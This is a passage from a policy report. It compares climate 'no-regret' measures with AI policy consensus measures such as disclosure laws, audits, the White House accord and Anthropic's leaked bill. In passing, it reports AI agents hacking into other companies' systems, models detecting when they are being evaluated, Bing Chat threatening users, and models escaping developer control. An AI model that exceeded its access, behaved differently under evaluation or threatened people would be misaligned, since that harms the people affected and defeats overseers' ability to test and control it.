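Such coalitions can also be too weak. In 2022, the United States introduced large tax credits for clean energy, and many of the factories that followed were in Republican districts. A group of House Republicans asked their leaders to keep the credits, but in July 2025 Congress voted to end many of them ahead of schedule. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner also warned that companies can use their influence to keep subsidies they no longer need.

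The Hartwell Paper, by 14 academics and policy writers, gave the fullest defence of starting from other benefits. It was published in May 2010, five months after governments failed to agree on binding emission limits in Copenhagen. The group argued that they failed because voters would not support a policy whose main purpose was to cut emissions at their expense. It recommended that governments instead pursue aims that people already had, such as access to energy, cleaner air and protection from extreme weather, and let emissions fall as a by-product. It also called for early action on soot and other pollutants that damage health as well as warm the planet.

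This resembles the no-regrets argument, but the group didn't limit itself to measures that pay for themselves. It proposed a low carbon tax, with the revenue reserved for research into cheaper clean energy. The later fall in the cost of solar power and batteries supports the emphasis on cheap clean energy. But part of that fall came from subsidies that governments justified on climate grounds, so it doesn't show that other benefits alone would have been enough. The paper's approach also doesn't guarantee how far or how fast emissions will fall.

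### The case for hedging

Many economists recommended hedging, a middle course between acting only when it is free and acting as if disaster were certain. It means taking some costly action now and adjusting it as knowledge improves. In 1995 the IPCC also said that the risk of damage, and people's aversion to risk, justified going beyond no-regret measures. It described the task as choosing a prudent strategy and revising it over time.

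The reasoning can be worked out in a simple model. Suppose a country has already carried out every free measure. In 20 years it will learn whether warming is serious, and if it is, the country will need to have cut emissions by a further 10 units. Cutting x units in either period costs x², because rapid cuts are disproportionately expensive. If the country cuts a units now and p is the chance that warming is serious, then

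expected cost = a² + p(10 − a)²

which is lowest when a = 10p ÷ (1 + p). At even odds, the best cut now is about 3.3 units.

| Policy now | Cost if warming is mild | Cost if warming is serious | Expected cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No costly cuts | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Hedge: cut 3.3 units | 11 | 56 | 33 | 11 |
| Act as if warming were certainly serious: cut 5 units | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |

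Stopping at no-regret measures has both the highest expected cost and the largest maximum regret. It costs nothing if warming is mild, but otherwise the country has to take all further measures in a hurry.

Economists disagreed about how large the hedge should be. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) argued in *Nature* that making most of the cuts later would be cheaper, because old equipment would have worn out and technology would have improved. In the example, halving the cost of later cuts lowers the best cut now from 3.3 units to 2. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997) replied in the same journal that energy systems change slowly, which makes waiting more expensive. Neither argument reduces the best cut now to zero, and Wigley and colleagues said that theirs was not a case for doing nothing.

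The model assumes that the first cuts beyond no-regret measures cost very little. If any carbon tax, however small, required an expensive new tax office or lost the government an election, someone who thought serious warming unlikely might reasonably choose none of these cuts. Under the model's assumptions, a person who puts the chance of serious warming at 10% should support a cut of about 0.9 units, and one who puts it at 90% should support about 4.7. They would disagree about how much to cut, but both would start before they knew who was right.

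## Which AI measures are defended as sound under any forecast?

Forecasters disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) as sharply as people disagreed about the climate in 1990. Some expect AI systems to surpass humans at nearly everything within years. Others expect change to be slow, as it was with electricity, while firms work out how to use the technology. Governments have to act before they know who is right, so several groups have looked for consensus measures, meaning AI policies that people support even though they disagree about how fast AI will advance or which risks matter most.

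### What the two camps agree on

In April 2025, two widely read publications set out the opposing views. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon far exceeding human abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual. That July, people from both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none. In November, these five and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

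They still disagree about the longer run. The essay uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, as well as they can but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet all six support these measures:

- a legal duty on developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, along with detailed reports on why they think their systems are safe;
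- independent auditors who evaluate systems during training and at the end of it;
- stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers;
- technical expertise inside government, for following AI's progress and testing systems;
- research on alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend, plus controls that would work even if alignment failed;
- a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres;
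- a government watch for companies that secretly automate AI research and make rapid gains.

They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

The six describe many of these actions as "sensible in any possible future world". They don't use the term "no-regret", but their reasoning matches UKCIP's definition for adaptation, which requires net benefits however the climate changes. The case for the measures if AI changes slowly is that today's systems already misbehave in ways that tests miss, so disclosure and auditing would be useful even if AI never surpassed humans. That is a good argument, but nobody in the group estimated what the measures would cost or how much harm they would prevent. The agreement is also among only six people, none of whom wants to stop AI development or opposes all new regulation.

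Their remaining differences affect how strict the measures would have to be. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so solving alignment is essential. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other controls more, and expect the need for real-world data to slow any AI that tries to improve itself. Both camps can therefore support audits for different reasons, but the six don't say what should happen if an auditor finds a system unsafe. Someone who expects strong AGI by 2033 would presumably want a regulator to be able to halt training, while someone who expects decades of gradual change might be content with a public report.

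### Which shared forecasts 2026 has tested

The six also agreed on several forecasts, one of which has already failed. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, a much faster method for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. The result refuted a hypothesis that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems were hard. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because they expect contact with the real world to slow AI down, and a computer can check a proof without it.

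Another forecast is close to coming true early. The six thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, without special tuning for each one. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched that test in March 2026, leading systems scored under 1%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The lower score is the fairer comparison because the forecast ruled out special tuning.

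They also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the parts still done by humans would hold it back. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research explained most of the increase. People can reasonably disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This strengthens the case for government monitoring of automated research, since even an evaluator with access to a company's data couldn't show the public much of what it saw.

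The other main forecasts were that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still fail at simple tasks by then, such as booking a flight. If strong AGI does arrive sooner, the measures the six agreed on will be more urgent but may no longer be enough.

### Scoring options against five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, took a more systematic approach in CFG's *AI Preparedness*. Its researchers started with more than forty policy options for Europe and tested them against five scenarios:

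- Plateau, in which progress slows;
- Big AI, in which a few firms dominate;
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete;
- Diplomacy, in which a serious incident or credible warning leads governments to cooperate;
- Takeoff, in which AI automates its own improvement.

Evaluators scored each option for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios. They also rated their confidence in recommending it, and each picked a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes, and calls them "robust". The scenarios are useful because they make evaluators consider how a popular idea might fail, but the scores are judgements that aren't based on measured costs or benefits.

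Ten of the twenty options are not specific to AI. One is to unify Europe's capital markets, so that a company could raise money across the EU without dealing with 27 sets of rules. CFG considers this critical if a few firms dominate AI, and still valuable but less urgent if progress slows. Other options would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign energy and materials, or protect tax revenue if AI replaces workers. Economists recommended unifying capital markets long before advanced AI became a policy concern, so the option is robust for much the same reason that insulation is no-regret. It also raises the same baseline problem as health care in climate adaptation.

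Political tractability is how easily governments could get an option accepted. CFG says it prioritized robust, tractable options over politically challenging ones. An evaluator could also leave an option out of the top ten because it seemed hopeless in parliament. But low tractability didn't automatically exclude an option. CFG kept the capital-markets reform despite rating it low on tractability.

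An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose evaluators score two options out of five.

| Option | Performance across scenarios | Tractability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the largest AI training runs | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Better pay for government AI experts | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Licensing ranks first on performance alone, but better pay ranks first once tractability counts equally. A reader who sees only the final list can't tell whether licensing is missing because it would do harm in some future or because voters or companies would resist it. Leaving out proposals with no chance of adoption is sensible for a group that wants results soon. But the list then includes only measures that are both useful and acceptable, so a measure's absence doesn't show that it is less useful.

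Unlike leak repair, CFG's options also depend on each other. CFG warns governments not to pick and choose among them. For example, a European research centre for advanced AI would need computing capacity that another option is meant to provide. If CFG is right, some of its options could lose money unless governments adopt the others.

Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025) explicitly selected eight proposals that the advocacy group considered both effective and feasible given their existing support. The first would require independent experts to evaluate every new model above a certain capability, and would forbid deployment until the developer had shown that the model was secure. As evidence of support, the paper cited an industry body that wanted the government to continue national security testing. But supporting government tests is a much smaller commitment than accepting that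 a failed test should block a product. Several other proposals, such as exercises to prepare for AI incidents and more money to enforce export controls, had support much closer to what the group was asking for.

In Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), two people who had guided AI policy under presidents of different parties called for steps that both parties could accept. Both expected AI to become one of the most significant technologies in human history and to help design still more powerful systems. Their agreement shows that the steps could survive a change of government, but not that they would be worthwhile if AI progress slowed.

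### Building capacity before the need is certain

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the fullest argument for preparing without knowing what is coming. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an announcement by the Institute for Law & AI, where both work, presents the essay as an answer to governments' fear that they must choose between too much regulation and too little. The argument has four premises:

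1. AI with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but start acquiring the information, staff and legal powers to write good ones later. Their list, which overlaps heavily with the one in the Asterisk essay, includes disclosure, reports to government, audits, whistleblower protection, safety tests and better pay for experts. They add tighter security against the theft of AI models. They estimate that an earlier American proposal would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months, and report that companies didn't object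 to the basic idea. If that is right, reporting would be a tiny burden on companies. Audits would cost more, and the government would bear the largest expense.

To avoid lock-in, Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update definitions, because a law can go out of date quickly. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. For the same reason, they oppose federal laws that would cancel state rules before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such proposal from a bill.

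Winter and Bullock call their proposals "win-win", meaning that the measures reduce risk without much harm to innovation. They concede that most would be redundant if AI progress stalled and it became clear that transformative systems were not coming. In adaptation terms, these are therefore low-regret measures, like the stronger foundations under the sea wall.

Whether such an option is worth buying depends on its price and its odds of success. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the money "a thousand times over". For that to be true, success would have to bring benefits worth 20,000 times the cost, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. A $1 billion programme would therefore have to bring $20 trillion in benefits. That is conceivable for an industrial revolution that goes well instead of badly,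 but a new agency might improve the outcome only slightly. The 5% also has to be the chance that the spending itself makes the difference, which is lower than the chance that transformative AI arrives. A more modest version of the argument is much easier to defend, because at the same odds the $1 billion programme breaks even if success is worth $20 billion.

Winter and Bullock's case for spending political capital as freely as money is weaker, because a government can't borrow more political capital. They note how rarely Congress passes laws. To people who want stricter rules, they argue that bans on advanced AI have no realistic chance in the near future, so those people should support capacity-building while they campaign for more. This is reasonable if the modest laws don't use up the attention that stricter ones would need.

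Critics might also worry that a government would misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and staff, which elected politicians can oversee. They left out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. But they acknowledge that the classic disasters, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, would call for quick and decisive action. Leaving out these powers makes their list easier to accept, but less useful in the cases that worry many of its supporters most.

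*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, looks for agreement at a more general level. It argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people can live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and if rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai reads the paper as a defence of humanity's capacity to choose its own direction. Few people would object to these conditions, whatever they expect from AI, but they are aims, and a government would still need measures to achieve them.

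In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a more specific proposal. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. They present this as an alternative both to winning the AI race and to slowing it. A country that fears AI-enabled weapons would probably want those defences under most forecasts, though a rival might see them as preparation for an attack.

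### What governments and companies have adopted

Some of these measures are now law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, compares California's law, SB 53, with the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. SB 53 covers companies that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. The EU's training threshold is 10²⁵ calculations. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act another way. A New York law similar to California's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

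The third system is the accord that President Trump and the heads of large technology companies reached on 29 September 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The table compares the three systems with the measures that both camps support.

| Measure | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
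| Disclosure of safety measures | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send some documents to the regulator | Companies will announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent audits | No duty to have one | Outside evaluators test new models unless these are as safe as earlier ones | Companies will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
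| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who assess or manage risk | Signatories promise not to retaliate | No dated commitment |
| Reports to government | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No dated commitment |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | European Commission enforcement from August 2026 | None |

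California's quarterly summaries come closest to monitoring for secret automation of AI research, because they cover models that a company uses internally. But the law mostly holds each company to its own promises, so a company that writes a cautious framework has more to comply with than one that writes a vague one. Most leading companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so the law may have changed less than it appears to, just as Green Lights members would have made some lighting upgrades anyway. The law does add a penalty for breaking the promises. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

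The accord followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies promised to keep their models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways, to work with independent auditors, and to have an independent committee of each company's board review its progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

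The original text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the deadlines set out in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By the end of December, each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board review by then, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor in December and keep its promise without completing an audit.

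Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor who checks only what the company chooses may miss what matters most. Still, six rival companies have accepted outside auditors in principle, which California's law doesn't require, and a later law could specify what the auditors must examine.

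It is uncertain whether such a law will follow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he opposes federal legislation, and Congress was still arguing over a bill in late 2026. The public might accept more than the companies have. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Neither the accord's commitments nor the list that the two camps drew up in 2025 includes slowing down.

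## Does the climate record carry over to AI policy?

The climate record carries over to AI policy only in part. It gives good reason to expect that measures everyone accepts will place little burden on those who accept them, and that they may be worthwhile but far too small. It is a poorer guide to timing and measurement. Governments may have much less time to correct a weak start on AI than on climate, and they have no agreed way to tell whether it is weak. Writers on AI have drawn lessons from how tobacco and oil companies resisted regulation, but the closer parallels with no-regret measures are mostly inferences.

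### What probably carries over

People who agree on a policy tend to choose one that requires little of them. Australia's 1992 strategy was meant to spare every industry and region, and the AI measures with the widest support mostly call for documents from companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then, many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had backed measures that kept options open or gave early warning, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

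In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell treat low cost as an advantage. They propose 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments and incident reports, and point out that leading developers had already publicly promised to adopt the most burdensome ones. Those promises make a law easier to pass, though it may then change little, as with Green Lights.

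Supporters of the no-regret measures also accept that these may become inadequate. Winter and Bullock write that strict rules could be necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. By June, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. He wants governments to treat advanced models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block a release. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably wait longer. As in 1990, agreement on the first measures does not settle when to adopt stricter ones.

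So far, there is little sign that disclosure laws have weakened support for further regulation. California passed its law in 2025, and New York and Illinois passed similar ones. Anthropic supported all three and then asked for more. But Amodei credits the change mainly to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, not to anything companies disclosed under those laws. Support that depends on alarming news could fade once the news passes, as concern about the climate has.

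Voluntary steps are as hard to evaluate as they were in the 1990s. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better ones. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both steps are sensible, but outsiders can't tell how much risk either removed, or whether the company would have needed the time anyway. Amodei warns against relying on self-regulation, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

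### Where AI differs

Insulation saves fuel even if the government does nothing more, but a disclosure law may achieve nothing unless somebody acts on what companies disclose. Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. A nutrition label is a process rule, and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Most of the AI consensus measures are process rules or build government capacity.

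Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm, and blocking any model forfeits 20 units of benefit. Without a test, the government does best to let companies release everything, with an expected harm of 10 units per model. A perfect test would identify the dangerous models, but its value depends on what the government can do with the results.

| What happens after the test | Expected cost per model | Value of the test |
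|---|---|---|
| The government can't block anything | 10 | 0 |
| The government must persuade a court, which agrees half the time | 6 | 4 |
| The government can block the model itself | 2 | 8 |

The first row is too pessimistic, because a company may hold back a model that fails a test, and customers or courts may punish a company that releases it anyway. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. They note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could lose them a lawsuit. A duty to keep records would remove that option. Still, the value of most AI consensus measures depends on a later step, so stopping after the first step would waste more than it did in climate policy.

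AI policymakers may also have much less time than climate policymakers had. Australia took 22 years to get from its first emissions target to a national carbon price, while Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI is about four years away. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968, but 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them in 1984. According to the report, society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

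If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, governments can start with cheap measures and strengthen them over decades. That approach is therefore safe only under some forecasts, even if each cheap measure is worthwhile under all of them.

Measurement is the other large difference. By 2003 the Canadian government's claims about its programmes could be checked against a 20% rise in the country's emissions. AI risk has no equivalent total. Bommasani and colleagues found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, and they report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Counting accidents doesn't solve the problem, because a run without accidents can hide a serious risk. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes made engineers more willing to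 neglect warnings. A weak AI policy could likewise look successful until it failed, while a good policy, such as requiring companies to report incidents, could look like a failure because it would probably raise the number reported.

### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Many AI measures produce information, so it matters whether better information would have changed policy in the past. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. In it, Bommasani and colleagues looked for cases in which companies knew more about a danger than the public did.

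Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed it in private research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required each packet to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line instead of stronger warnings, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weaker federal rules overrode state efforts. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to share what they knew, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

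The warning label was cheap, harmless and better than nothing, as a no-regret measure should be, but it also helped companies avoid stronger measures.

The oil industry's record overlaps with the history of "no regrets". In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned the institute that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In 1990, the chair of the institute's climate task force recommended only measures that were sensible in their own right.

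Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions. That is plausible for the 1970s and early 1980s, but the White House did not lack information when it refused an emissions target in 1992. Disclosure helps most when governments would act if they knew more, and it couldn't have changed the minds of officials who objected to the cost.

Their other main case concerns lock-in. Engineers designed the early internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1988, researchers had long known that its security was weak. That year, a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count connected machines, but it spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained when the network became commercial.

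Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. The feared harms of tobacco and oil were real, so these cases also can't show how often early warnings are wrong.

### Do demands for evidence cause delay?

Casper and colleagues go further and argue that demands for better evidence can delay regulation. The examples they criticize include Newsom's veto and a 2024 article by Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others, who wanted a high standard of evidence for risks before governments adopted "highly committal" policies.

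Their first objection is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers can more easily study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. Technology companies also pay for much of the research. If regulators wait for evidence while opposing the rules that would produce it, they may wait indefinitely.

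They also compare a 2024 congressional letter opposing the California bill with 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer, who thought climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The passages are hard to tell apart. George H. W. Bush made much the same case in 1990 when he called for more facts.

Similar words don't prove that the motives are similar, though, or that the speaker is wrong. The evidence on smoking was already strong in 1965, whereas in 2024 the evidence that AI models could help someone kill large numbers of people was thin, as the letter stated. That evidence grew quickly, and by June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues had reported that an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists and that several companies' own tests had come close to their warning levels. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote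 the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the article.

The strongest part of their argument is the distinction between substantive rules and process rules. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

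The two sides have moved closer on this point. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as ways to generate evidence. The report also rejects waiting for harm to occur, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

The objection that premature rules do damage applies mainly to substantive rules. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept people burning dirtier fuels, and that the resulting pollution probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Rules are hard to change once industries and agencies have adapted to them, so a bad rule causes lock-in as a coal plant does. Amodei gives a similar reason for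 Anthropic's decision to back only transparency at first. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the worst dangers.

Process rules can go wrong too. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a policy analyst quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, favours a national transparency law but warns that 50 state laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". His worry is reasonable if states adopt 50 incompatible forms, but only a few had passed such laws by late 2026. This worry is also the main argument for replacing state laws with a federal one.

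### A federal bill that would have overridden state laws

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, published a draft AI law that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The same month, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

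On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the bill with what Amodei publicly asked for before and after the leak.

| | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or private bodies they license |
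| How the government stops a dangerous model | It can block deployment, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | It can block releases and also internal training and use, under a defined procedure |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a bill with a narrow power to block models. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. In return, the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child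 safety or civil rights.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would give the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that judges would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of failing to block it.

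Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that escapes control or automates research. The draft would have required outside evaluation, which California's law doesn't. In some respects, then, it would have improved on the state laws already in force. Its main drawback is that it would have stopped states from passing stronger rules. That makes it a clearer case of possible substitution than anything in the survey experiments on carbon taxes, because the law itself, rather than a change in public opinion, would have prevented the next step. The tobacco label is a close precedent. Howard's no-regrets policy in Australia, by contrast, did not stop New South Wales from starting its own emissions trading scheme.

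*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that any override should be narrow. Federal law already does this for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The risk thresholds, he wrote, came from Californian law and were probably due for review. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He also defended the override on political grounds, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that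 doesn't also limit regulation.

Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse the power, but thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters may be irreversible. Both concerns are serious, and quick judicial review after a temporary block would address much of each. Cimino may well be right about the political reason, but it also supports the critics' case, since it suggests that agreement on cheap federal measures requires accepting a limit on costlier ones. The American delegation made a similar bargain over the climate convention in 1992.

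The substitution has not happened. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put Anthropic on the defensive, and by 30 November Amodei was publicly asking for licensed evaluators again. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. A compromise that overrides state laws in exchange for federal rules could therefore return.

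### Four questions for transparency rules and government expertise

The climate record suggests four questions to ask about any measure that people with different forecasts support:

1. Does it beat inaction in every scenario?
2. Does it make the next step cheaper?
3. Is there a trigger for that step?
4. What does it displace?

Transparency rules nearly pass the first question. If AI progress stalls, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork, but governments that buy AI systems will still know more about them. The rules could do harm if they forced companies to publish security details or trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock want companies to send that material to the government in confidence. Government technical capacity, meaning officials who can test advanced models and judge a company's safety claims, costs taxpayers more and is only a low-regret measure.

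Capacity does better on the second question. A licensing scheme, an audit requirement or a court case against a dangerous model would all need officials who understand the technology, and governments take years to recruit them and set up secure testing. Transparency rules help less directly, by giving auditors written commitments to check. In theory they also supply the evidence for better laws, but Amodei changed his mind because of a discovery by his own company, which it might well have announced without any law. Unlike solar subsidies, transparency rules do not create a group with a strong interest in further regulation. Independent evaluators might become such a group, but if developers choose and pay them, they could come to prefer lenient rules.

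Neither measure includes a trigger for further rules. California's law requires companies to report serious incidents, but it doesn't commit the state to any further rule if the reports are alarming. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which legislators write in advance and which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. That condition is hard to choose when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. Legislators could instead use an event, such as a licensed evaluator's finding that a model can help make a biological weapon. Companies already set thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, but they can also change them.

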